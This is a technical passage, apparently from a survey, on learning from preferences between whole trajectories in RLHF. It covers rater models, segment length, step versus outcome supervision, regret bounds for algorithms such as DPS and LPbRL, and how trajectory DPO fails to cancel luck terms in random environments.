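The accounts also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Someone who judges outcomes may prefer a trajectory in which a person buys a lottery ticket and wins, while someone who judges decisions will not. In the version of the two-turn example where one user in five gives up, the instant answer has a regret of 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 and the question has none. A rater who judges decisions therefore prefers the question with probability $\sigma(0.4) = 0.60$, whether or not the user gives up. To judge this way, the rater has to know how users usually behave.

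Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether developers can steer raters towards a particular preference model. Displaying the computed partial return or regret of each segment brought people's answers close to the intended model, but computing those numbers requires already knowing the reward. Training people to follow a model also worked, but when people in a follow-up had to apply that training in a new domain, their answers no longer conformed to one of the models, perhaps because the task was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models in some settings. If a developer asks "which is better?" without saying whether luck should count, the rater has to decide, and that decision affects what the label means.

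### Clips and single frames

In the earliest experiment on length, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on comparisons of single frames as well as on their usual clips of one to two seconds. Using 700 labels and averaging five runs, they found that clips worked much better, and judged that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match them. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame.

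A program labelled the clips in this test, always choosing the one with the higher true reward, so the advantage of clips can't have come from people understanding them better. It more likely came from each label covering more behaviour, and that gain doesn't continue indefinitely as trajectories get longer.

Christiano and colleagues report more informal evidence about people. On Atari games, they often found longer clips easier to compare because single frames gave too little context. On Q*bert, an agent trained with human labels never got past the first level, and they suspect that the short clips were confusing.

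### Whole conversations against single turns

Lang and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on teaching conversations. A teacher model explains a topic to a student model, which may learn best from discussion, lectures or hands-on activities. The teacher starts without this information, so finding it out early can improve the rest of the conversation. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences in place of human raters.

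Their single-turn baselines were stronger than having a rater judge only the immediate appeal of a reply. In one, the rater saw two possible replies at the same point in the conversation and was told to judge them by their effect on the whole conversation, so the rater had to look ahead. In the other, the researchers continued the conversation from each reply to its end and had the rater compare the results.

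The fairest comparison keeps the learning method the same by using ordinary RLHF on both sides. Lang and colleagues also tested their own new algorithm, MTPO-τ, which learns by comparing the policy's conversations with those of a slightly modified copy of itself. Its results therefore reflect a change of algorithm as well as a change of feedback.

| Trained on whole conversations | Trained on single turns (RLHF) | Judge | Share of comparisons won by whole-conversation training |
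|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Rater told to look ahead | Flan-T5 XL | 60% |
| RLHF | Rater shown continuations | Flan-T5 XL | 59% |
| RLHF, 770 million parameters | Rater told to look ahead | Gemini Ultra | 55% |
| RLHF, 3 billion parameters | Rater told to look ahead | Gemini Ultra | 82% |
| MTPO-τ, 770 million parameters | Rater told to look ahead | Gemini Ultra | 72% |
| MTPO-τ, 3 billion parameters | Rater told to look ahead | Gemini Ultra | 93–95% |

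The last row gives a range because the two published figures for that pair do not quite add up to 100%.

The second row is the most informative. That baseline gave the rater the same instructions as the whole-conversation method, and the rater did not have to guess what would happen next, yet it still lost 59% to 41%. Lang and colleagues suggest that the continuations no longer represented the policy accurately as training changed it, much as the label on the weak assistant went out of date. They add that two replies at the same point share everything before it, so comparing them cannot show whether a different opening would have led to a better outcome.

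The result depends heavily on the model, with figures of 55% and 82% in otherwise similar rows. Both models are small by current standards. The judge also scored complete conversations, which the whole-conversation methods had been trained on. That is arguably the right test, but no people took part.

In a second experiment, a model sold cars and its score depended on the sale price. A high opening price can look like a bad move by itself and still be part of a good strategy. When trained with the paper's main algorithm on preferences between whole conversations, the model scored 58.6, compared with 58.4 when trained on the price itself and 53.2 with multi-turn RLHF. Whole-conversation labels evidently held enough information for this task. The experiment had no single-turn learner, so it didn't test whether shorter comparisons would have done worse.

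### Step preferences for agents

Recent work on tool-using agents addresses the credit-assignment problem, which is the difficulty of telling which steps in a long run contributed to its outcome. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) trains an agent on pairs of complete runs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy using preferred and rejected examples without fitting a separate reward model. The paper recommends this approach where rewards for single steps are hard to define, but acknowledges that it gives only coarse supervision.

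*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) builds preference pairs at several levels from the same expert runs. For a trajectory-level pair, the agent attempts the whole task, and its run becomes the rejected example beside the expert's. For a step-level pair, the agent takes over partway through the expert's run, chooses its own next action and continues to the end. Even a step-level pair therefore consists of two complete endings, the agent's and the expert's, that follow a shared beginning.

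*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) takes preference pairs only from steps in failed runs where a different action would have led to success. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) also compares candidate steps after a shared beginning, but for reasoning tasks. Its method requires only a judgment of which candidate is better, not the exact chance that the reasoning will succeed from there.

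These pairs avoid the mistake in the two-turn example when the comparison includes the endings. Continuing from both the question and the instant answer gives totals of 2 and 1, so the question is preferred 73% of the time instead of 12%. The shared beginning cancels out, which leaves fewer steps that could explain the preference. However, Lang and colleagues' second baseline worked in a similar way and did worse than whole-conversation training. The continuations presumably also have to be regenerated as the policy improves.

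They also take a lot of computation. Trying one alternative at every step of a 20-step run, and continuing each to the end, means generating about 210 steps instead of 20. The environment must also be able to restart from the middle of a run. A developer can often restore a coding task to a saved state, but cannot return a real user to where they were before the third message.

### Checking each step in mathematics

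The best-known case for judging parts comes from mathematics. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a proposed solution is correct. Under outcome supervision, the verifier learns from whether the final answer is right, which a program can check. Under process supervision, it learns to predict a person's marks of whether each step is correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that process supervision improved performance by about 8%, and estimates that the same gain would otherwise have needed roughly eight times as much training compute.

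Mathematical steps suit this treatment because, unlike clarifying questions, they can usually be checked immediately. If a line of algebra is wrong, later steps won't make it right. Step marks also identify solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake, which an outcome label would reward. However, step marks are absolute marks, not preferences, so the result does not directly compare step preferences with trajectory preferences.

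Preference methods soon made the same shift, from comparing full chains of reasoning towards judging individual steps, according to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). One method in the survey, Step-Controlled DPO, introduces errors at chosen steps, so the location of each error is known in advance. The survey concludes that training on such signals leads to more faithful and interpretable reasoning than training on final answers alone. Other work avoids human labels for individual steps, either by estimating a step's quality from the outcomes that follow it or by training on outcomes directly.

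Judging each step also requires more labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes an assistant that checks regulatory compliance in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Process supervision needs 12 labels per case, while outcome supervision needs only the final verdict. The difference in effort may be smaller than 12 to 1, because an expert probably has to check most of the steps anyway to give a careful verdict.

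### When outcome labels are nearly as good

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome labels are not inherently much worse than step labels. Their learner is given a fixed dataset of trajectories with only the total reward of each. It fits step rewards whose sums best match those totals, then trains on them as if they were the true step rewards.

The estimates may add up correctly on trajectories like those in the dataset but not on those the new policy produces. Jia and colleagues consider two ways to measure how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. Trajectory coverage is the largest factor by which any complete trajectory is more likely under the new policy than under the old one. State-action coverage is the same measure for taking one action in one state. For both, a smaller number means better data.

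For example, suppose there are 20 steps with two possible actions at each. The data come from a policy that picks at random, and the best policy always picks the first action. The best trajectory is then $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely under the best policy as under the random one. But if the state records only the step number, each action in that trajectory is only twice as likely. Jia and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed to learn from outcome labels can be bounded using the per-action ratio, whereas researchers had generally expected it to grow in proportion to the whole-trajectory ratio.

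They extend the result to preferences between whole trajectories. With $n$ comparisons, the average error in the predicted reward gap between trajectories from two policies is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\, V_{\max}\, e^{2V_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is the state-action coverage number, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $N$ is the number of candidates the learner considers, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure.

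The proof uses the fact that different trajectories pass through the same state to limit how errors on individual steps can cancel out. In a single trajectory, an estimate can be 0.5 too high early and 0.5 too low later, and the total will still be correct. But suppose two beginnings lead to the same state, with an error of +0.5 on the first and −0.5 on the second. What happens next depends only on the state, so the same endings follow both beginnings, and no error on the endings can cancel both. Matching the totals therefore forces all the common routes into a state to have similar errors. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and good coverage keeps them rare under the new policy too.

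The result depends on strong assumptions. The true reward must be among the candidates and must be a sum over steps, with each step's reward depending only on the current state and action. Raters' preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The data must cover every policy the learner might return, although a more cautious algorithm that uses the total rewards needs coverage only of the best policy. For DPO, Jia and colleagues also assume a deterministic environment, a policy class that contains the best regularised policy, and a limit on how far policies can depart from the reference policy.

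The guarantee also leaves out factors that grow as a power of the horizon. The number of comparisons needed to hold the bound steady is proportional to $H^3$, and $H^3$ is 1,728 for a 12-step task. Raising $V_{\max}$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the required number by more than 200. The bound may be loose, but "not much worse" in this sense still allows a large practical difference.

The result is even weaker for language models. When the state is the entire text so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same state, so state-action coverage is as bad as trajectory coverage. In the 20-step example, the factor is a million again instead of two. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that choose one token at a time, and the same reasoning applies to a conversation whose state is the full transcript. Their strongest results apply best to robots and other systems that can reach the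 same state by many routes, and even there the results measure the amount of data needed, not the time raters spend.

It also matters what raters of single steps estimate. If each step's reward is its advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than what some fixed policy would achieve on average from the same state, the best policy stays the same. Rewarding each step with all the reward expected from then on can change which policy is best. Suppose one route gives a reward of 0 and then 3, and another gives 4 and then 0. The second is better, with a total of 4 rather than 3. But scoring each step by expected future reward gives the first route 3 at both steps, a total of 6, because it counts the later reward twice. The second route still gets 4, so the learner picks the worse one. A rater who looks ahead at every step can cause this error if the algorithm adds up the scores.

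### What long trajectories cost the rater

Christiano and colleagues found that contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. For very short clips, contractors spent most of their time understanding the situation. Beyond a certain length, response time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips in that range. The time needed to understand a situation is also a reason to label all the steps of one run rather than isolated steps from many runs, because the rater has to take in a new context for each isolated step.

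A timing rule from two-second clips may not hold for agents that work for hours, but it is possible to estimate the labeling cost roughly. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 labels at about 5 hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. If reading two long agent transcripts takes an hour, 5,000 comparisons take 5,000 hours and cost about $36,000 at the same wage. Raters who can judge hours of legal or programming work would charge far more.

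Long transcripts also strain memory, and a rater who has lost track may guess. Christiano and colleagues allowed for guessing by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however clear the difference. For two trajectories one point apart, a label keeps about 77% of its information about the gap if the guessing rate is known to be 10%, and about a fifth if it is known to be 50%. Even in a much smaller task, *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) had people control only two or three simulated characters at a time, because more would have made annotation difficult.

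Raters have less to read when the runs they compare share a beginning. If two 100-page transcripts have their first 80 pages in common, the rater reads 120 pages instead of 200. Comparing segments also takes less time, and it narrows down where the difference lies. But if a segment stops early, the rater again has to consider what would happen next. Knox and colleagues describe a clip that ends just before a speeding car crashes into a wall. Its summed reward is higher than that of a clip in which the car escapes with a scrape, although most people would presumably prefer the escape.

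A method that learns from segments therefore needs a model of how raters treat what happens after a segment ends. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between partial return and regret. In this model, raters consider where a segment is heading, but they don't need to know the environment as thoroughly as the regret model assumes, because watching the segments may teach them enough to extrapolate.

If raters judge by summed reward, comparisons between segments of equal length also can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step, because it raises both sums equally. But if a task can end early, that constant can change which behaviour is best. An agent that loses a point per step hurries to the goal, while one that gains a point per step avoids reaching it. In some of Knox and colleagues' grid worlds, learning from partial return performed catastrophically until they added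 a workaround. Comparing complete trajectories of different lengths avoids this problem, because the constant is added more times in the longer one. For this reason, a developer who relies mainly on segments could include some complete trajectories.

The right length for a segment depends on how soon consequences appear. In the two-turn example, a segment that ends with the clarifying question is no better than a single-turn comparison, because the rater can't see what the question led to. The segment needs to include the user's reply and the assistant's next message, but not the rest of the conversation.

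## How does an algorithm learn a policy from trajectory preferences?

To plan well, a learner has to know how the environment responds to each action and which trajectories the rater prefers. It can observe the environment's responses directly by acting, but it learns the rater's preferences only from labels on pairs of trajectories. It has to choose which trajectories to run while it is still unsure about both.

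### Sampling two plausible models

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, handle this uncertainty by drawing at random from it. Their algorithm, DPS, keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over all the models of the environment and the reward that the data still allow. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw two models from the posterior. Each one specifies how the environment responds and how much reward each action earns in each state.
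2. For each model, compute the policy that would be best if the model were true.
3. Run both policies in the real environment, which produces two trajectories.
4. Ask the rater which trajectory is better.
5. Update the posterior.

The random draws make the learner explore. While the posterior is broad, the two models differ a lot, and so do their policies. As it narrows, both policies approach the best one, and the learner loses less reward by running them.

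The learner updates its beliefs about the environment mostly by counting. Suppose it starts with beliefs equivalent to having seen one user reply to a clarifying question and one give up. If it then sees three more users reply and one more give up, it estimates the chance of a reply as 4 in 6, or 67%.

Updating the reward is harder, because the label covers the whole trajectory. DPS describes a trajectory by how often it visits each pair of state and action. If $z$ is the difference between the counts of $\tau^1$ and $\tau^2$, and $r$ lists the unknown rewards, the analysis assumes that

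$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \tfrac{1}{2} + r^\top z.$$

This is a linear link. A link is the function that turns a reward gap into a chance of winning, and in the Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic function. With a linear link, ordinary Bayesian regression can estimate the rewards. If $y_i$ is $+\tfrac12$ when the rater picks the first trajectory of pair $i$ and $-\tfrac12$ otherwise, the estimate is

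$$\hat r = M^{-1} \sum_i y_i z_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the estimate is pulled towards zero. DPS then draws its rewards from a normal distribution centred on $\hat r$, with a spread proportional to $M^{-1}$.

For example, suppose the first two trajectories match except that the winner took action $a$ once where the loser took action $b$. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimated reward of $a$ rises to $1/6$ and that of $b$ falls to $-1/6$. The variance of the difference between them drops to a third, before the common scaling, and the variance of their sum doesn't change. If the trajectories had differed at several steps, this first update would have spread the credit over all of them in proportion to the difference in counts, and later comparisons would have to separate those steps' effects. An action that neither trajectory took keeps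 its full uncertainty, so sooner or later a random draw gives it a high reward and one of the planned policies tries it.

Novoseller and colleagues prove that the expected cumulative regret of DPS grows at the rate

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the total number of steps taken. Four times as many steps mean only twice the total loss, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero. However, the rate is asymptotic, meaning that it describes the long run and promises nothing after any given number of steps. The proof also depends on the linear link, under which an extra point of reward always adds the same chance of winning.

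In simulations, DPS clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method and came close to an algorithm that saw the true reward of every step. A program produced the labels by noisily comparing total rewards. Even the largest problem, getting an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth, had only 100 states and three actions. Counting visits to states doesn't carry over to conversations, where almost every transcript is a state the learner has never seen.

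### Keeping every policy that might be best

Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, LPbRL, keeps every policy that could still be the best and runs the two whose comparison would be most informative. It uses the logistic link and features of the whole trajectory, and it makes no random draws.

Let $\phi(\pi)$ be the average features of the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces. If the learner knows how the environment works, it can compute these averages without running anything. In round $t$ it estimates the weights $w_t$ from past labels by maximum likelihood. It also keeps a matrix $V_t$ that adds up the outer products of the feature differences between all the pairs of policies it has run. The uncertainty about the reward gap between two policies whose features differ by $z$ is then proportional to

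$$\|z\|_{V_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top V_t^{-1} z}.$$

The learner keeps a policy $\pi$ as a candidate if no other policy $\pi'$ beats it by more than the uncertainty allows:

$$\big(\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\big)^\top w_t + \gamma_t\, \|\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\|_{V_t^{-1}} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } \pi',$$

where $\gamma_t$ sets the width of the confidence interval. Among the candidates it runs the pair with the largest $\|\phi(\pi_1) - \phi(\pi_2)\|_{V_t^{-1}}$.

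Suppose there are two features, and $V_t$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because past comparisons mostly tested the first feature. A pair that differs by 2 in the first feature scores $\sqrt{4/100} = 0.2$. A pair that differs by only 1 in the second scores $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, so the learner compares the second pair. It also loses fairly little performance by running these two policies, because both are still candidates and neither can be much worse than the best policy unless the uncertainty is large.

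With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$R_T \le \big(4\kappa\beta_T + 2\alpha_T\big)\sqrt{2Td\,\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{TB}{\kappa d}\Big)},$$

$$\beta_T = \sqrt{\lambda}\,W + \sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\delta} + 2d\log\Big(1+\frac{TB}{\kappa\lambda d}\Big)}, \qquad \alpha_T = 20BW\sqrt{d\log\frac{T(1+2T)}{\delta}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $B$ and $W$ are the maximum norms of a trajectory's feature vector and the weight vector, respectively. The constant $\kappa$ is again the inverse of the logistic function's smallest slope, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, which must be at least $B/\kappa$. $\beta_T$ accounts for the error in the estimated weights, and $\alpha_T$ accounts for the difference between the features of the trajectories the rater saw and the average features of the policies that generated them.

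Both terms grow with $\sqrt d$, so the regret grows as $d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms and the constants. This is close to the best possible rate for linear problems. The horizon doesn't appear explicitly, but $B$ and $\kappa$ depend on it. The paper's abstract gives a different bound for this case, with factors for the number of states and the horizon that are not in the theorem.

The bound shows how regret scales, but it is a poor estimate of how large the regret will be. When $B = W = 1$, no policy can lose more than 2 points per round. With ten features and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound stays above that worst case until about 100 million rounds.

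When the learner doesn't know the environment, it estimates the transitions from its own experience and widens the confidence intervals for policies that rely on actions it has rarely tried. The bound becomes

$$\kappa d\sqrt T + H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAdTH} + HS\sqrt{AdTH},$$

up to logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning from preferences, and the other two are the cost of learning the environment.

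The search is hard to carry out. The reward may depend on the whole history, so the best policy may too. With two states, two actions and three steps, the learner must act after 42 possible histories, so there are $2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion, deterministic policies. If the policy could depend only on the step and the current state, there would be 64. The learner must also compare each policy with every other to decide whether to keep it. Dynamic programming usually avoids such searches by working backwards one step at a time, but it doesn't directly apply here because the distance between two policies' average features isn't a sum of rewards. DPS avoids the search by assuming additive rewards and planning for one sampled model at a time.

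Chen and colleagues consider methods of this type impractical for language models, but one part of the idea can still be used. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) computes a bonus that is larger in directions that past comparisons covered poorly and adds it to an ordinary training objective.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) reuse ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms instead of designing a new one. They place an interface between the algorithm and the rater. After the algorithm runs a trajectory, the interface returns a numerical reward for it, querying the rater only when necessary.

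At the start, the interface runs a random policy once and stores the result as a reference trajectory $\tau_0$. It also keeps the set of reward functions that fit the rater's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory $\tau$, the interface checks how much $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$ varies across the functions $r$ in this set. If it varies little, the interface returns the value from any one of them without asking the rater. Otherwise, it has the rater compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, converts the win rate into a reward gap, and removes the functions that don't fit that gap.

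For example, if $\tau$ wins 73 of 100 comparisons against $\tau_0$, the algorithm receives a reward of about 1.0. Measuring rewards relative to $\tau_0$ shifts them all by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same.

The guarantee has four conditions:

- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The link is known.
- The slope of the link never falls below some positive number $\alpha$ over the possible range of reward gaps.
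- The ordinary algorithm still works when its rewards contain small errors.

Wang and colleagues show that the last condition is mild. For problems with finitely many states and actions, algorithms can typically tolerate errors of order $\epsilon/H$ without needing more data, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall of the final policy.

The conditions on the link matter more. Suppose the best of three outcomes beats the middle one 73% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time, and the best beats the worst 95% of the time. Under the logistic link, the rewards are 3, 2 and 0. The middle outcome is then better than a gamble with a 65% chance of the best and a 35% chance of the worst, which has an expected reward of 1.95. But another increasing link could produce the same win rates from rewards of 2.2, 1.2 and 0. The gamble would then be better, with an expected reward of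 1.43. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even with only two possible links.

Under the four conditions, the algorithm needs exactly as many runs of the environment as it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

up to logarithms, where $d$ measures the complexity of the reward functions (roughly the number of features, if the reward is linear) and $g$ is the reward error that the algorithm tolerates. The number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of runs. If the environment is complicated but the reward is simple, the learner may run a million trajectories and have the rater judge only a small share of them.

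*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) describes the result as proof that RLHF has no higher sample complexity than standard reinforcement learning. This is true if sample complexity counts only runs of the environment, as Wang and colleagues use the term, but the algorithm also needs preference labels. It may need a very large number of them when trajectories are long, because $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially with the largest reward gap. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the factor $1/\alpha^2$ is 26 for one step and about 485 million for ten. Learning from preferences therefore takes little more data than learning from rewards only when the reward range is small.

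Wang and colleagues also build preferences directly into one algorithm. The number of comparisons this version needs grows in proportion to $d$, rather than $d^3$ when the same algorithm is used through the general interface, but it also depends on the complexity of the environment.

### Choosing a better opponent

The interface compares every trajectory with one from a random policy, so its labels become less informative as the learner improves. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem for single replies by replacing the weaker model in each pair as training proceeds.

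The SE-POPO algorithm divides training into intervals. Within each interval, one reply in every pair comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed opponent, which at first is the reference policy. The policy trains on the labels, with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the opponent. This bonus makes the algorithm optimistic about replies it hasn't tested enough. At the end of each interval, the trained policy becomes the next opponent.

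A weak opponent is still useful for a while. Suppose the best policy would beat it 99.9% of the time, and an interval of training produces a policy that comes within ten percentage points of that. The new policy wins about 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 2.2 points. It is clearly better than the opponent, though the labels can't show how far it is from the best policy. Repeating the process with the new policy as the opponent gains at least a constant amount of reward each time, so the number of intervals needed is about the reward range $R$. Once the policy leads its opponent by no more than one point, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in win rate. This factor is linear in $R$, whereas it would be exponential with a much weaker opponent.

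Learning a policy with a shortfall of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $dR^7/\epsilon^2$ samples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. $R^7$ falls below $e^{2R}$ only when $R$ exceeds about 7, and below $e^R$ only when $R$ exceeds about 22, so the theoretical gain is greatest when some replies are far better than others, as when a question has a single correct answer.

The experiments support the mechanism, though the gains are small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds with ordinary DPO, sampling either both replies in each pair from the current policy or one of them from the initial model. After two rounds, both versions beat the initial model about 87% of the time. After three, the version with two current replies won 91.2% of the time and the other version 89.4%. The published average reward for the third round is higher for the version with the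 lower win rate, but the two rewards appear to be swapped, because the main results list the higher one for the version with two current replies. The full algorithm reached a win rate of 92.4%, against 91.3% for ordinary DPO. A reward model supplied all the labels, and the full algorithm's replies were slightly longer.

Chen and colleagues leave multi-turn training to future work. Wang and colleagues' interface would presumably benefit from it too, since there is no reason to expect a random trajectory to be a good standard for judging a skilled policy.

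### Training the policy without a separate reward model

DPO starts from the same objective as ordinary RLHF, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a single reply, the policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

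$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible replies. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both replies answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO therefore puts the log-ratios of the policy being trained into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the observed labels.

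For a trajectory, each action also affects what comes later. Let $V_h(s)$ be the penalised reward that the best policy expects from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards, with $V_{H+1} = 0$, and let

$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

be the same quantity after taking action $a$, where $s'$ is the next state. The best policy has the same form as before at every step, with $Q$ in place of the reward:

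$$\pi^*_h(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

Solving for the reward of one step gives

$$r(s_h,a_h) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_h(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)} + V_h(s_h) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big].$$

Adding up the steps and collecting the values that belong to the same state yields

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) = \underbrace{\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*_h(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}}_{\text{log-ratios}} + \underbrace{V_1(s_1)}_{\text{start}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}.$$

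If the environment is deterministic, the next state is always the expected one and every luck term is zero. If the two trajectories also begin in the same state, the start term cancels in the difference. Only the log-ratios remain, and the trajectory form of DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_h\mid s^w_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w_h\mid s^w_h)} - \beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_h\mid s^l_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l_h\mid s^l_h)}\right)$$

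over pairs of a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained.

Rafailov and colleagues derived this form for the tokens of a reply, where the next state is always known, and *2D-DPO* (2024) writes out the same cancellation step by step. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extends it to agents that solve math problems by writing and running code. Running the same code produces the same output, so the condition holds. The loss includes only the tokens the model wrote, not the code's output.

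With this loss, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on grade-school problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on a harder set. A program labelled the runs by checking the final answers. The method also collected new runs in every round, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from comparing whole trajectories.

### What fails to cancel when the environment is random

A developer could easily overlook the luck terms by taking the DPO formula for single replies and replacing the probability of the reply with the probability of the whole trajectory. The environment's probabilities appear under both $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so they cancel in each ratio, which gives exactly the loss above. Xiong and colleagues warn that this shortcut doesn't always lead to the best policy, because the rewards that the rater judges still depend on luck.

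Suppose the two-turn assistant can ask a question or answer instantly, and has no further choices after that opening message. One user in five gives up when asked. Answering earns 1. Asking earns −1, then 3 if the user replies or 0 if the user gives up, so the second turn is worth 2.4 on average. The luck term is therefore +0.6 when the user replies and −2.4 when the user gives up. Asking earns an average total of 1.4, which is 0.4 more than answering, so at the penalised optimum the log-ratios must favour asking by 0.4.

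Trajectory DPO learns only from the labels. Asking wins 73% of comparisons when the user replies and 12% when the user gives up, or 61% overall. The loss fits this rate by giving asking a lead of 0.44, which is close to the true difference in average value. Suppose instead that only 30% of users reply, but the second turn is then worth 12. Asking is now worth 2.6 on average, 1.6 more than answering, but it wins only 38% of comparisons because it loses most of those in which the user gives up. The loss therefore trains the assistant to ask less often, and collecting more labels does not correct this error.

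The problem arises whenever a user's reply or a changing website is part of the state. In *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), the assistant can ask for missing information, call a tool or finish, and the states include the user's messages and the tool's responses. DPO's derivation covers the deterministic tools in such a system but not the users' replies.

Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the values $V_h$ with a separate network and adding the luck terms to the loss as a correction. They leave this to future work and note that it would make direct training less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning, which also estimates values.

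In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), another term fails to cancel when the two trajectories differ in length. The method replaces the penalty on the policy with one on how often the agent visits each combination of state and action, so every step contributes the same constant, $\log Z$. If the winner has five steps and the loser has three, some of these constants remain. The method removes them by normalising for length, which also gives different steps different weights. The derivation above avoids this problem because the values of the intermediate states cancel within each trajectory, whatever its length.

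### The reward is still there

DPO fits a reward to the preference labels, although developers often describe it as learning directly from preferences. The policy itself defines this reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so DPO needs no separate reward network. Rafailov and colleagues show more generally that a language model is always the optimal solution for some reward over tokens.

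The same is true of the other methods, and it is easier to see in them. DPS estimates a reward for every state and action, Pacchiano and colleagues estimate a vector of weights, and Wang and colleagues' interface keeps a set of reward functions. Learning from preferences doesn't protect any of these methods if the rater's judgements don't fit the assumed form of the reward.

Suppose a user likes one clarifying question but finds a second annoying, so that conversations with zero, one and two questions are worth 0, 1 and −1. A learner that gives every question the same reward $w$ values these conversations at 0, $w$ and $2w$. It will prefer to ask twice if $w$ is positive and never to ask if $w$ is negative, and no number of labels will lead it to ask exactly once. The method of Pacchiano and colleagues allows a designer who expects this problem to add a feature for repeated questions.

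DPO has a similar problem. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible replies, so most reward functions don't correspond to any policy the model can represent. DPO then fits the closest reward function that does, and which one counts as closest depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset.

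Their example has three replies with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and chooses the replies with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, so all three are equally likely. Almost all the comparisons are between the first reply and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$, which makes the first reply more likely but also makes the second, the best of the three, less likely.

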